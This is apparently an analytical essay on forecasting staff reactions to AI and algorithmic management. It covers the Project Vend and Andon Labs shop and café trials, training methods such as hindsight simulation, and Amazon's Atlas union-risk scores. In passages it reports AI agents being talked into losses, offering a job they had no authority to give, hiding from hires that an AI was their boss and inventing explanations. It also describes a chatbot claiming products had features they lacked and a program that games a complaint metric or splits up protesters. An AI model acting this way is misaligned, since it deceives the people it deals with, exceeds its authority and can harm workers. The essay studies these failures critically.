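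Accuracy also varies between groups. *SimBench* found that models predicted the responses of specific demographic groups less accurately than those of people in general. When Kolluri and colleagues used fine-tuning, one measure of demographic bias fell by only 10.6%. A simulation of Boston that correctly predicted the average parent's reaction could still have been wrong about parents in low-wage jobs. The NAACP opposed the plan because those parents would have difficulty rearranging their work.

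A model may also predict a result accurately because it has memorized it. A current model asked to predict how steadier schedules would affect sales at Gap, for example, may well have been trained on the published result. Hewitt's team checked for this by separately analyzing experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4 was trained. The correlation was 0.90, no worse than for the rest. In the SocSci210 test, the model's exposure to published results was presumably the same before and after fine-tuning, so memorization alone is unlikely to explain the 26% gain. Memorization therefore doesn't seem to account for most of the accuracy in these two studies, though it could still inflate the score on any famous experiment.

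### From answers to months at work

All five tests used answers people gave or choices they made in surveys and experiments. An employer needs to know what people will do over several months, in a group that has a history with its managers. A good score on these tests is therefore not evidence that a model can forecast resignations, grievances or strikes.

A language model that perfectly predicted survey answers could still mislead an employer about how workers will behave. In a British survey, two thirds of people disapproved of AI managers, but workers who had an AI manager for a personality test behaved just as they did under a human one.

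History is also hard to put into a description. Someone simulating New Jersey's police could mention the union's requested raise in the prompt, but only if they already knew it mattered. A simulated worker who answers alone, like most participants in the experiments on AI managers, never sees a colleague walk out. *SimBench* calls for tests of interactive and open-ended simulations, which would be closer to a workplace than a questionnaire is.

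### An AI shopkeeper and its customers

Trials of AI managers avoid the problem of simulated people by using real ones, but they involve very few people. In 2025 Andon Labs and the AI company Anthropic set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. A version of Anthropic's model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop and dealt with the customers, who were Anthropic employees. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius lost money in the first phase, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. It also gave out discounts indiscriminately, which causes a second-order reaction because customers who hear about a discount will ask for one too.

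For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools and added another AI agent, Seymour Cash, as its boss. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. However, Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, which cost the shop more per sale than discounts did. It approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. The shop started to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have been despite Cash.

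Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. An employer who uses one AI to check another's decisions about staff may therefore get less protection than expected. Anthropic got better results from a procedure that made Claudius look up costs and delivery times before answering a request. Its prices and promises then became more realistic.

Claudius also tried to hire a person who told it that people were stealing from the fridge. It offered them a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, far below California's minimum wage, but backed off when a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. Another time, a staff member told Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the new boss. Claudius ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir was now the chief executive.

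Most of this was customers trying to trick the agent for fun, with nothing to lose. Wall Street Journal reporters later talked a similar machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). But after many months, Anthropic's own staff grew tired of pressing for deals, and an AI-run shop in the office began to seem normal. Someone who had watched only the first few weeks would have expected the tricks to continue.

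Anthropic suspects that many of the mistakes happened because the models were trained to be helpful and so acted like "a friend who just wants to be nice." The same training might explain why simulated people are too agreeable. If so, it could make AI managers too lenient and forecasts of staff reactions too optimistic, and neither error would correct the other if a firm used one model for both jobs.

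### Hiring and scheduling people

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses with human employees. Luna runs the shop in San Francisco, and Mona, an agent that uses Google's Gemini, runs a café in Stockholm. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent in each business directs other agents that handle purchasing, customers and logistics. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened résumés, interviewed people by phone and made the offers.

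Luna offered some applicants a job after a single call of five to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they lacked retail experience. SFist (2026) reports that Luna did not tell its first two hires in their interviews that an AI would be their only boss. Luna never advertised the job both with and without this disclosure, so nobody knows whether disclosure would have put good applicants off, as Luna had predicted.

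Luna was worse at routine management. It lost the staff rota on the opening weekend and had to email its employees to ask if someone could come in, and one did. Such lapses happen because a business's full history is too long for a model to process at once, so the agent has to save notes and look things up, as Anthropic explains in its account of the lunchroom shop. Luna can write a rule one month and fail to look for it the next, as it did with its attendance policy.

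The AI agents Luna and Mona were lenient with staff. The most detailed account comes from TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarized a report by The Decoder, so the figures are second-hand. The agents approved all 26 leave requests and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. Luna also approved a seven-day run of shifts that may have broken California labor law. It eventually recommended dismissing one worker, who had once opened the shop 68 minutes late when nobody else was on duty. Luna formally recorded six of that worker's 17 late arrivals.

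The Next Web, however, reports that Luna gave escalating warnings and arranged extra training for months before the dismissal. This account and the one in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) may cover different periods. The Next Web also gives the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star gives it as Claude Opus 4.8.

After the dismissal, Andon Labs presented the same decisions to seven AI models, three times each. The table shows how much the outcome depended on what people at the lab said, both to Luna and in these 21 replays.

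| Decision | Recommendation at first | After people at the lab stepped in |
|---|---|---|
| What to do about the late worker | Luna suggested a spoken warning | Luna recommended dismissal, once a researcher mentioned earlier formal talks with the worker |
| Whether to hire a replacement with several warning signs | Hire, in all 21 replays | Check references first, in 18 of 21, after a reminder of what the dismissed worker had done |
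| Whether to hire that applicant when no referee could be reached | Hire, in 17 of 21 | Luna's applicant was rejected, because the lab now required at least one reference |

Each agent had the relevant facts or could have looked for them, but usually didn't use them until someone brought them up. A store manager with ten minutes to approve a rota may not know which fact to mention, so human review may protect workers less in an ordinary business than it did at a lab studying every decision.

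Leniency may also be temporary. Four of the seven models recommended dismissal in all three replays, and more capable models did so more consistently. GPT-4o, an older model that Andon Labs tested separately, chose dismissal only 20% of the time. Capability doesn't fully explain the difference, since OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended dismissal, and three runs per model are too few to rank them precisely. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson has warned that companies are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals," The Star reported. Staff reactions to an AI boss that approves every leave request may therefore be a poor predictor of their reactions to a stricter one.

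### What staff and customers made of it

Even with a boss as indulgent as Luna, some employees called reporting to an AI "nauseating" and "disgusting", according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. These quotes come from a few people at one business and don't show whether the workers objected to Luna's decisions or to having an AI boss at all.

Luna also combined loose enforcement with close monitoring. Moneywise reports that Luna saw on the security cameras that an employee was using a phone during a quiet spell, and updated the staff handbook. Given Eurofound's findings on monitoring and well-being, generous leave may not make up for the monitoring.

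An AI manager's explanations can also be unreliable. In a phone interview with NBC, Luna explained why it had chosen a brand of tea for the shop, then emailed to admit that the shop doesn't sell tea. It wrote that it tended to make up plausible details "under conversational pressure." An employee who asks why their shift has moved puts it under similar pressure. An invented reason could do more harm than no reason if someone later finds out it was made up.

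Baristas at a café in Stockholm made fun of their AI manager, Mona, for its strange purchases. Mona had ordered 120 eggs, though the café had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called the shelf the "Hall of Shame," according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

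The baristas' corrections gave Mona soft information it needed. The shelf is harder to interpret. It may have been a sign that the baristas had lost respect for Mona, or a joke that made the job more fun and entertained the customers. Purchasing records would show only the eggs and tomatoes, not how the baristas reacted to them.

None of these workers had as much at stake as an ordinary employee. Andon Labs guarantees their pay and says nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. That may make them more willing to put up with a strange boss, or to laugh at it. The businesses are also too small and new to show whether a grievance against an AI manager would spread.

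Customers at the San Francisco shop pay by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna. One who bought granola bars found the voice "too AI-y," according to NBC News (2026). When a reporter tried to buy a candle, Luna asked which one, but the candle had no label. Two doctors from a Boston hospital visited in June while Luna was offline, and the employee couldn't take their money because the staff didn't have permission to accept payments. The doctors spent about two weeks emailing Luna to buy two mugs, which arrived broken, according to The Next Web. A human manager away for the afternoon would probably have let the employee use the till.

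By the time of the dismissal, the shop's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,200. Petersson blamed Luna's leniency and lack of business sense, according to Ynetnews. The employee's lateness was probably a minor cause of the decline. A visitor in September, whose report Slashdot reposted, found no customers and nothing useful to buy, and better punctuality would not have done much to fix either problem.

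## Ways to build reactions into training and optimization

A forecast of how staff will react can improve a rota only if the scheduling program uses it. Researchers have tried several ways to make that happen. Some need only a record of what the software recommended and what people did instead, while others need trials on real staff or months of work with the people affected. Most of the evidence comes from small studies or simulations, and none of it covers resignations or strikes.

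### Changing advice that people would reject

In Alibaba's warehouses, a program tells packers which items go in which box and in what order. It focuses on filling the boxes well. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by switching to a larger box. These changes slowed packing and used more material.

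Sun and colleagues give two reasons for the departures. Sometimes packers have information that the program lacks, and their own solution is better. For instance, they might see that a vase needs padding. At other times the instructions are too fiddly, and packers can't or don't want to follow them exactly.

The researchers trained a model to predict which packages packers were likely to move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba tested this for two weeks in 2018, randomly assigning each order to the new program or the old one. The experiment covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to another summary by Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022). Among the packages the model flagged, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and the average packing time fell by 4.5%.

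The fall in switching may be partly automatic. If a program recommends the larger box from the start, a packer who would have chosen it anyway no longer counts as departing from the plan. The time saved is better evidence that the new instructions helped. But packers would have left about 70% of the flagged packages in the smaller box, so a program that recommended larger boxes for all of them would waste cardboard on most of them.

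This method needs many repetitions of the same decision, with records of both the advice and what people did. Amazon could collect such records when managers override its load-balancing program, but copying Alibaba's method there might backfire. If the program stopped requesting workers whenever it predicted a refusal, this would reward managers for refusing, including any who were hoarding staff.

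McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) write in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* that designers of decision aids often focus on predicting outcomes and don't model how the advice will change a person's decision. They cite evidence that such aids repeatedly fail to improve human decisions.

A system can fail by giving advice that works only if people follow all of it. Suppose two plans each have two steps. The ambitious plan saves $1,000 if a manager takes both steps but loses $1,000 if the manager takes only one. The modest plan saves $300 for each step taken. If the manager skips each step half the time, at random, the ambitious plan loses $250 on average and the modest one saves $300. But if the manager accepts half of all plans in full and rejects the rest, the ambitious plan saves $500 on average and the modest one still saves $300.

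*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) shows that, in general, when people either follow a plan throughout or ignore it throughout, the best advice is the plan that would be best if everyone followed it, no matter how often people ignore it. The program's advice needs adjusting only when people follow some parts of a plan and ignore others. Override records can show which of these people are doing, so a firm should check them before it makes its plans less ambitious.

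### Finding the cost curve with trials

The staff in the slack-hours example can't refuse to lose their hours the way a packer can reject a box on the spot, and their reaction appears later as sick days, slower work and resignations. To choose how many hours to cut, the firm has to know how the cost of these reactions rises as it cuts more.

Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method. The organization first tries randomly chosen settings, records the data each one produces, and fits a line to show how the data shift with the setting. It then uses that line to simulate the data for settings it has never tried, and picks the setting that does best.

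The slack-hours firm saves 2,000*x* dollars a week by cutting *x* hours per worker. Reactions to the cut cost it 250*x*² dollars, but it doesn't know this formula. Suppose it tries cutting two hours at some sites and six at others. The table scales the results to 100 workers.

| Hours cut per worker | Saving | Cost of reactions | Cost of reactions per hour cut | Net result per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
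| 2 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $500 | $3,000 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $9,000 | $1,500 | $3,000 |

A firm choosing only between the two trials would have no reason to prefer either. In the fourth column, the cost per hour cut rises by $1,000 over four hours, or $250 for each extra hour, and a straight line through the two points starts at zero. For a cut of *x* hours, the cost per hour is therefore 250*x* dollars, and the total cost is 250*x*². The net result is 2,000*x* – 250*x*², which is highest where 2,000 = 500*x*, at four hours. The firm hasn't tried a four-hour cut, but can expect a net gain of $4,000 a week from it.

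A third trial, at eight hours, would test whether the straight line holds. The line predicts a cost of $2,000 per hour at that point, or $16,000 in total. If the actual total were $30,000, the firm would know that reactions get worse faster than the line predicts.

Modest measurement errors do little harm. If chance raised the measured cost at six hours from $9,000 to $10,500, the same calculation would give a cut of 3.4 hours. The firm would then make about $3,900 a week, about $100 less than the best possible.

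Miller and colleagues tested their method on a simulated bank whose applicants alter their details to get a loan. Their method needed a few thousand data points, while one that merely tried settings and moved toward the better ones had not fully settled after a million. But both of their tests simulated linear reactions, as the method assumes, so the tests show that it is efficient if people react that way, but not whether they do. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the linear assumption as one choice among several and mention a later method that covers a different family of reactions.

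In a workplace, the trials would have to last long enough for people to react. The firm should also test different cuts at different sites, because people who have just lost six hours will react differently to a two-hour cut. Since the number of trials grows with the number of settings, an employer could use this method to choose the amount of slack or the notice given for a shift, but hardly to choose every entry in a rota. If everyone would walk out at a cut of seven hours, the firm would not learn this from trials at two and six.

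Some models do account for the way past decisions affect people's later behavior. *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement* (2025) studies 412 Food Rescue, an American nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops to charities. The organization alerts volunteers to trips through an app, and the way it does so changes how they behave later. The paper treats the problem as a "restless bandit," in which each volunteer has a state, such as eager or tired, that can change even when the program doesn't contact them. The program must divide a limited number of alerts among volunteers and regions while accounting for those changes. A rota program could treat staff goodwill the same way, although it would need data on how quickly goodwill falls and recovers.

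### Training against simulated people

Trials on staff are slow, and some would be cruel. An alternative is to simulate people using records of real behavior, train a program on the simulations, and test only the trained program on real people.

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI company DeepMind, built people's reactions into training in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*. They used an investment game for groups of four. In each round, one player received ten coins and the other three received between two and ten each. Everyone chose how many coins to put into a shared fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among the players.

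The researchers recorded about 4,000 people playing early versions of the game and trained neural networks to imitate how they contributed and voted. A program then tested rules on these virtual players and learned which rules won the most votes. New groups of real people played ten rounds under the program's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to play again for more money. The researchers added the new data to the virtual players' training data and repeated the process.

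| Rival to the program's rule | Share of real players who preferred the program's rule |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets an equal share | 66.2% |
| Everyone gets back their own contribution plus 60% | 60.8% |
| Shares depend on the fraction of their coins that people contribute | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on purely self-interested virtual players | 57.2% |
| People trained for about an hour to divide the fund | 63.3% |

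The winning rule mostly rewarded people for the fraction of their coins they put in, so a poor player who gave everything did well. But it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. In the most unequal groups, it did no better than the third rival in the table.

The fourth rival came from the same kind of training, except that its virtual players only tried to maximize their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, it learned to pay mainly the three poorer ones, who could outvote the richer one. The richer player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up worse off, including the people the rule was supposed to help.

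An extreme version of that rule shows why. If the richer player has ten coins, the three poorer players have two each, and everybody contributes everything, the fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6. The poorer players could then share it and get about 8.5 each. Once the richer player stops contributing, the fund grows only from 6 coins to 9.6, and the poorer players get 3.2 each. When everyone started with the same amount, the two rules were about equally popular, so a simple model of self-interest may be good enough where people think they start as equals.

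Unlike the isolated workers in most experiments on AI managers, these players could react to each other, because they saw everyone's contributions after each round. However, they were strangers who played for under half an hour, and they lost nothing by voting against a rule.

A workplace version would need records of thousands of people facing much the same decision. Simulated staff based on language models might substitute for those records, but they are often too alike and too agreeable. This matters more when a program trains against them, because it searches for whatever they accept and will find where they accept too much. The main protection is Koster and colleagues' last step, testing on new people and correcting the virtual ones, but an employer in a hurry might skip it.

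Votes may also be the wrong objective. Koster and colleagues warn that their method could favor a majority at a minority's expense. In a store with 20 day staff and 10 night staff, a rota that gives every unpopular shift to the night staff could win 20 votes to 10, and half the night staff might then quit.

### Rating advice after its consequences

Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People usually choose before anyone has acted on either answer, so a model can learn to give advice that sounds good but turns out badly.

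In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models to advise customers on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot had access to the features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. One customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three had. A model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them had it.

The researchers' alternative, hindsight simulation, delays the rating. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. Another model then supplies the outcome, such as whether the television has the right resolution. The simulated customer says which of two conversations was better only after learning the outcome. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each task, then had 200 real people use chatbots trained with the two methods.

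| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' rating before they knew the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Customers' rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (–1 to 1) | –0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that asked customers for a rating at the end of the chat would have found nothing wrong with the first model. A two-month pilot that ends before the staff react has the same problem. The study used small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, and their answers to the human participants were written in advance, so the size of the effect could be quite different for the much more capable models of late 2026.

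The outcome simulator works from the facts and the customer's decision, without access to what the chatbot told the customer. Liang and colleagues argue that the method therefore works even when the simulator makes mistakes, since the chatbot can't raise its score by saying things that bias the simulator toward a better outcome.

For management advice, the simulator would have to predict what staff do in the weeks after a decision, which is much harder than checking a television's resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not be enough for long processes with several stages. To check the simulator against real outcomes, the employer would need records of past decisions, what managers told staff, and what happened over the following months.

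It would also be harder to keep the simulator independent of the AI's words. Workers in Chen and Horton's study accepted a pay cut more readily when they heard a reasonable explanation, so the simulator would have to take the announcement to staff as input, as part of the decision. The AI might then learn wording that satisfies simulated staff but annoys real staff. The simulator could still exclude whatever the AI says to persuade the manager.

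Hindsight ratings also depend on who gives them. Unlike a shopper rating advice about a television they now use, a manager rating advice about the Saturday shift doesn't work that shift. If only managers rate the advice, training on hindsight ratings will teach the model to avoid reactions that hurt the manager's results and to ignore those that hurt only the staff. Staff would have to rate the outcomes too, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give their ratings.

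The timing of the rating also matters. The hypothetical supermarket saved $420 a week after overtime, but spent $3,000 to replace the cashier who quit. It would be about $1,300 worse off after four weeks but, if nobody else left, nearly $19,000 better off after a year. A rating after one week would be too early to include the resignation, while one after a month would be too low because it would include the full cost of replacing the cashier but only four weeks of savings.

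### Letting the people affected set the objective

These methods all try to predict how people will respond to an objective that somebody else has chosen. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) instead asked the people affected to choose the objective. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, where staff had to decide which charity got each donation. Sending food to the nearest charity saved volunteers time but often favored wealthier areas. Twenty percent of the charities received 70% of the donations.

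Over a year, 23 participants from the organization's staff, volunteers, donors and charities helped build a program to make these choices. They compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance, poverty rate and size. The researchers used each person's answers to train a model of their priorities, which scores each option by adding up its features, weighted by those priorities. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who got as far as choosing between the two, ten chose the trained model and five chose their own rules.

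For each donation, every participant's model ranks the charities, and the program combines the rankings with the Borda rule. Last place on a list earns no points, the next place up earns one, and so on. Suppose five workers vote on three rotas. Three rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Rota A gets six points, B gets seven and C gets two. B wins even though most of the workers put A first, because two put A last. A rule like this could have counted against start times that a minority of Boston's parents hated.

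On average, participants gave the organization's staff 46% of the voting power, the charities 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Nearly everyone was glad that a human dispatcher still made the final choice from the program's top 12 suggestions. One employee pointed out that the computer would never have information such as which charity loves peaches and makes pies with them.

The researchers ran the program on 1,760 past donations. The half of the charities that received least would have got about 20% of the donations, up from about 5% under human dispatchers. More food would also have gone to poorer areas, and the median trip would have been 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. The researchers assumed that volunteers would accept the new trips as readily as the old ones, so the test measures only first-order effects.

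The evidence on reactions in *WeBuildAI* comes from interviews. All the participants said that including different groups made the program and the organization seem fairer, and four felt more motivated to get involved. One volunteer, however, trusted the organization less after she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food. Participants chose to join the study, and eight dropped out before the end, so it can't show how the program would seem to the many volunteers and charities who had no part in building it.

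The staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short trips. An unexpected benefit of the models was learning that this wasn't true of all of them. One volunteer's model put most of the weight on travel time, but another's gave equal weight to travel time and the charities' needs. One employee suspected that "you end up hearing from the people who care." A program trained only on complaints could likewise miss the views of people who don't complain.

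An employer could apply the method to shifts or tasks, given a few features that everyone understands. CEPS suggests that workers could rate tasks, name preferred colleagues and limit their weekly hours. It also notes that a 2021 German law lets works councils bring in an outside expert when they examine such systems. But *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) found that participatory AI projects vary widely and lack shared principles. In *WeBuildAI*, the food rescue participants could see their own models voting. Boston's survey of parents reached far more people, but the district then set the answers aside.

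### Measuring reactions that spread

Whichever method an employer uses, it has to measure how people react, and an experiment that compares staff within one workplace can give the wrong answer. Suppose a store puts 50 of its 100 staff, chosen at random, under a new program. Their output falls by 10%. They complain to the other 50, whose output falls by 6% in sympathy. The experiment shows a loss of about 4%, but using the program for the whole store would reduce output by at least 10%. The experiment can also overstate the loss, if people are upset mainly because the colleague beside them has kept the old arrangement.

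Alibaba's packing experiment has a milder form of this problem. It randomized orders, so the same packers presumably received both the old and the new instructions. If the better instructions made them trust the program more, they would have followed the old instructions more often too, and the comparison would have missed that gain.

Cluster randomization avoids this, because anything that spreads within a store then counts as part of the effect. But people in the same store resemble each other, so each extra person adds less information. The usual correction divides the number of people by 1 + (*m* – 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of people per store and ρ is the share of the variation in their behavior that lies between stores. With 28 stores of 30 people and a ρ of 0.05, the 840 staff provide about as much information as 343 unconnected people would. Hiring more staff in each store would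 help only a little, so the employer needs more stores.

Some grievances spread further than that. Couriers share screenshots across a city, and a union can tell workers at every warehouse in a country what happened at one. The cluster then has to be a city or a region, and few employers operate in enough of them. A company that plans to use a program everywhere can at least introduce it at sites in random order, so that the sites still waiting serve as a comparison for a while.

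### Stand-ins for strikes

Strikes are too rare for most employers to learn from directly. Suppose 1% of a firm's 200 sites have a strike in a normal year, and the firm introduces a new program at half its sites that doubles their risk. After a year, it can expect one strike at the sites without the program and two at the sites with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting the doubling would require about 2,300 site-years of data from each group. With 100 sites in each group, the firm would need about 23 years to collect it.

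Resignations, overrides and complaints are far more common, so a program could learn from those instead. But each can fall while discontent rises. Complaints drop when the people who complain have left, and overrides drop when the software no longer allows them. It helps to track several signals together and to record which employees they come from. At Gap, the turnover rate did not show that experienced staff had become less likely to leave.

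Language models have made written complaints easier to count. *RescueLens* (2025) describes a system that 412 Food Rescue has used since February 2025. Every day a language model sorts the previous day's feedback from volunteers into seven categories and adds it to the organization's database. Once a month the system produces a ranked list of donors and charities and rewrites directions for drivers. An employer could sort comments about a new rota in the same way and compare sites week by week, though it would still hear only from people who chose to write.

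A signal becomes less reliable once a program is optimized to improve it. A program that loses points for each complaint could raise its score by giving the worst shifts to people who never complain. One safeguard is to leave some signals, such as an anonymous survey run by somebody else, out of the objective and use them only to check the rest.

Employers also don't know how well these signals predict strikes. To find out, researchers would have to compare sites that later had a strike with similar sites that didn't, probably across many companies, since no single company has enough strikes to study. Even a good signal of average discontent could miss the one person whose walkout would lead the others to follow. Staff may also stop complaining or answering surveys if they suspect their employer will use what they say against them.

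## Using predictions to remove grievances or to weaken protest

An employer that expects a protest can prevent it by fixing what people are angry about or by making it harder for them to protest. The main objection to training software to anticipate reactions is that the software may not distinguish between the two. If its objective counts unrest only as something to reduce, anything that lowers predicted unrest improves the score, whether it helps the staff or harms them.

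Suppose the supermarket's staff are angry because their shifts change at short notice. The scheduling program predicts that absences, resignations and the risk of a walkout will cost $1,000 a week, and it compares two remedies.

| Policy | Weekly cost of the policy | Predicted weekly cost of unrest | Total | Effect on staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | None |
| Post rotas two weeks ahead | $300 | $200 | $500 | They can plan child care and second jobs |
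| Put the six most vocal people on separate shifts | $100 | $200 | $300 | Shifts still change at short notice, and six people lose contact with their friends |

Predicted unrest is the same under both remedies, so the program chooses by cost and separates the six, which is $200 a week cheaper. It can break up a protest this way without being told to.

Suppressing protest can also cost the employer money. Staff who can't complain effectively may quit or work less, and a program that predicted those losses would be less likely to recommend separation. But this protects workers only if they have other jobs to go to. Some harms also provoke little reaction, like the lower pay under the rule-based AI in the Minecraft experiment, and a program that looked only for unrest would count that lower pay as a saving with no drawback.

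An employer can also distort measurements of discontent. The Intercept's *Democrats Press Amazon on Legality of Worker Chat App* (2022) describes a proposed Amazon chat app for workers that would have blocked words like "union." The lawmakers told Amazon that if it was worried about workers discussing "restrooms," it should treat them better. Their letter, from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022), also objected to a possible ban on discussing "TOT," or time off task. If a program measured discontent from messages in such an app, blocking "restrooms" would remove complaints about restrooms from the data without improving the restrooms.

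### How Amazon scores its warehouses

Amazon and its grocery chain, Whole Foods, were already trying to predict union activity in 2020. According to OnLabor (2020), Whole Foods scored stores on more than two dozen measures, including turnover, safety violations and distance from a union office. A store could reduce its safety violations by treating people better. But the model also rated stores with more racially diverse staff as less likely to unionize, so a manager could improve the score just by changing whom the store hired.

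An Amazon memo from February 2020, seen by Recode, proposed software to map unions alongside other "threats" such as crime and weather. About half of the software's 40 or so data points concerned unions or employee issues such as mandatory overtime. The sociologist Teke Wiggin told The American Prospect (2025) that Amazon had gone further and turned management systems into tools for quashing dissent.

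A newer Amazon system, Atlas, became public through a legal dispute with Unifor, a union that represents workers at a warehouse in Delta, British Columbia. Amazon had to hand over internal documents, which appear to be training material for Canadian managers and contain data from 2024. *Documents reveal how Amazon managers are trained to spot union activity* (Sagan, 2026) described them in June. By then, the province's labor board had ruled that Unifor could not use the documents in its cases because its original complaints did not concern training.

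Most of the detail comes from two later articles, *How Amazon Busts Unions, In Its Own Words* (Fong, 2026) and *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions* (Rosenblum, 2026). The writers are colleagues, both are hostile to Amazon, and both got the documents from Unifor. Their interpretations may be one-sided, but they quote Amazon at length.

Atlas takes in what Amazon calls "hundreds of data points" about each site. According to Rosenblum, these include injuries, turnover, completed training, local minimum wages, union activity at nearby workplaces and building temperature. Amazon also collects comments from its internal message board, workers' answers to its daily questions, and posts on Reddit. AI picks out common phrases, and Atlas tracks how many people react to a comment and whether they agree.

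The calculation also includes managers' reports of organizing, each with a severity score. Union card signings and work stoppages both count as "high severity." The result is a "Labour Continuity Score" between 100 and 900, and a lower score means Amazon expects more trouble. Amazon then sorts its sites into five tiers.

| Tier | What it means |
|---|---|
| 1 | Workers are signing union cards or a union is running a campaign |
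| 2 | Amazon expects the site to reach Tier 1; scores are between 200 and 300 |
| 3 | Amazon considers labor activity possible |
| 4 | Lower risk |
| 5 | "No immediate perceived risk" |

The documents also list what workers at individual sites complained about. At a sorting center on Staten Island, the main topics were bathroom and rest breaks, equipment, managers and the temperature. Press's examples from Tier 2 include work rates in Riverside, California; favoritism in Chicago; shifts and attendance in Bessemer, Alabama; and women's restrooms in Portland. Several of these complaints are about the kinds of decision that management software makes. Amazon could have used the same list to change its work rates and schedules.

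### Whether Atlas predicts or only keeps score

Tier 1 mostly records what has already happened. Two of its 16 sites, Coventry and Sutton Coldfield, were in England, and Amazon did not need a model to find union activity at either. Novara Media's *Amazon ‘Uses AI in Warehouses to Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions’* (2026) reports that Coventry had an active organizing campaign and Sutton Coldfield had already had a strike.

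Fong reports that a mathematical forecasting model moves sites between the other four tiers. It is less clear whether the model was trained on past strikes and union drives or people at Amazon decided how many points to give each warning sign. Rosenblum describes the result as a point system, which could come from either method. The documents do show that AI analyzes what workers write.

There is little evidence on whether the forecasts are accurate. The warehouse in Riverside had the lowest score in Tier 2, at 223, and workers there have since walked out three times. That is one successful forecast, and Press may have mentioned it because it was striking. A proper test would compare how often workers later organized at sites in each tier.

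Even that test could mislead, because Amazon acts on the scores, which makes them performative predictions. If the company sends help to a low-scoring site, or pressures workers there into giving up, a correct forecast can look wrong. To measure accuracy, Amazon would have to leave some low-scoring sites alone, which it is unlikely to do.

### The charge and Amazon's reply

The GMB, the British union that lost a recognition vote at Coventry by 28 votes in July 2024, has called tools like Atlas "Orwellian." *Amazon uses AI to monitor union risk in UK warehouses* (Breese, 2026) reports a GMB organizer's claim that Amazon uses the technology to outmaneuver workers who want to organize. Garfield Hylton, a GMB member at Coventry, said the monitoring undermined workers' right to decide for themselves.

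Amazon denies using Atlas to surveil individuals. "This is site/building level activity only," a spokesperson told Breese, adding that the company does not track anyone's opinions or union membership. Amazon says Atlas shows where staff need more support and helps the company address the issues they raise.

Some of the documents fit that reply. Amazon analyzed comments on its message board and found that the top issue in 60% of North American regions was treatment by process assistants, the hourly workers who help supervise others. The analysis mentioned favoritism, rudeness and low morale. A company trying to improve its warehouses would need this information.

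But the score measures the risk of labor activity, not how well Amazon supports its staff. According to Breese, the documents describe higher scores as "better" for the company's leaders. A site's score could rise because Amazon fixed the restrooms or because workers gave up on the union while the restrooms stayed broken. Scoring whole sites also doesn't prevent managers from looking for individuals. Sagan reports that the same training material asks managers to find "informal leaders" whose colleagues listen to them, and to talk to these leaders often.

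Amazon's actions at Delta are better evidence than the scores because the labor board examined them. In February 2024, Amazon sent in its Rapid Response Team, whose managers questioned workers one by one. Absent workers got phone calls that Amazon described as "wellness checks." The board found that the union drive was one reason Amazon sent the team and that the calls were meant to tell people about the drive. Amazon said the team was there to identify and address workplace concerns.

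The board also found that after Unifor applied to represent the workers, Amazon tried to hire more people to dilute the union's support. Managers discussed sending another 400,000 items through the warehouse to justify 50 new hires. British Columbia certifies a union without a vote if at least 55% of workers have signed up. If 280 of 500 workers (56%) have signed and the employer then hires 50 people who haven't, the share falls to 51%, even though nobody has changed their mind and their grievances haven't been resolved.

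The interference backfired in July 2025, when the board let the Delta workers unionize without a vote. Amazon is challenging that decision in court. Delta was in Tier 1, but its union drive had been public since the previous fall, so Amazon could have reacted the same way without Atlas. A forecast would let an employer start interfering earlier, when there is less for a labor board to notice.

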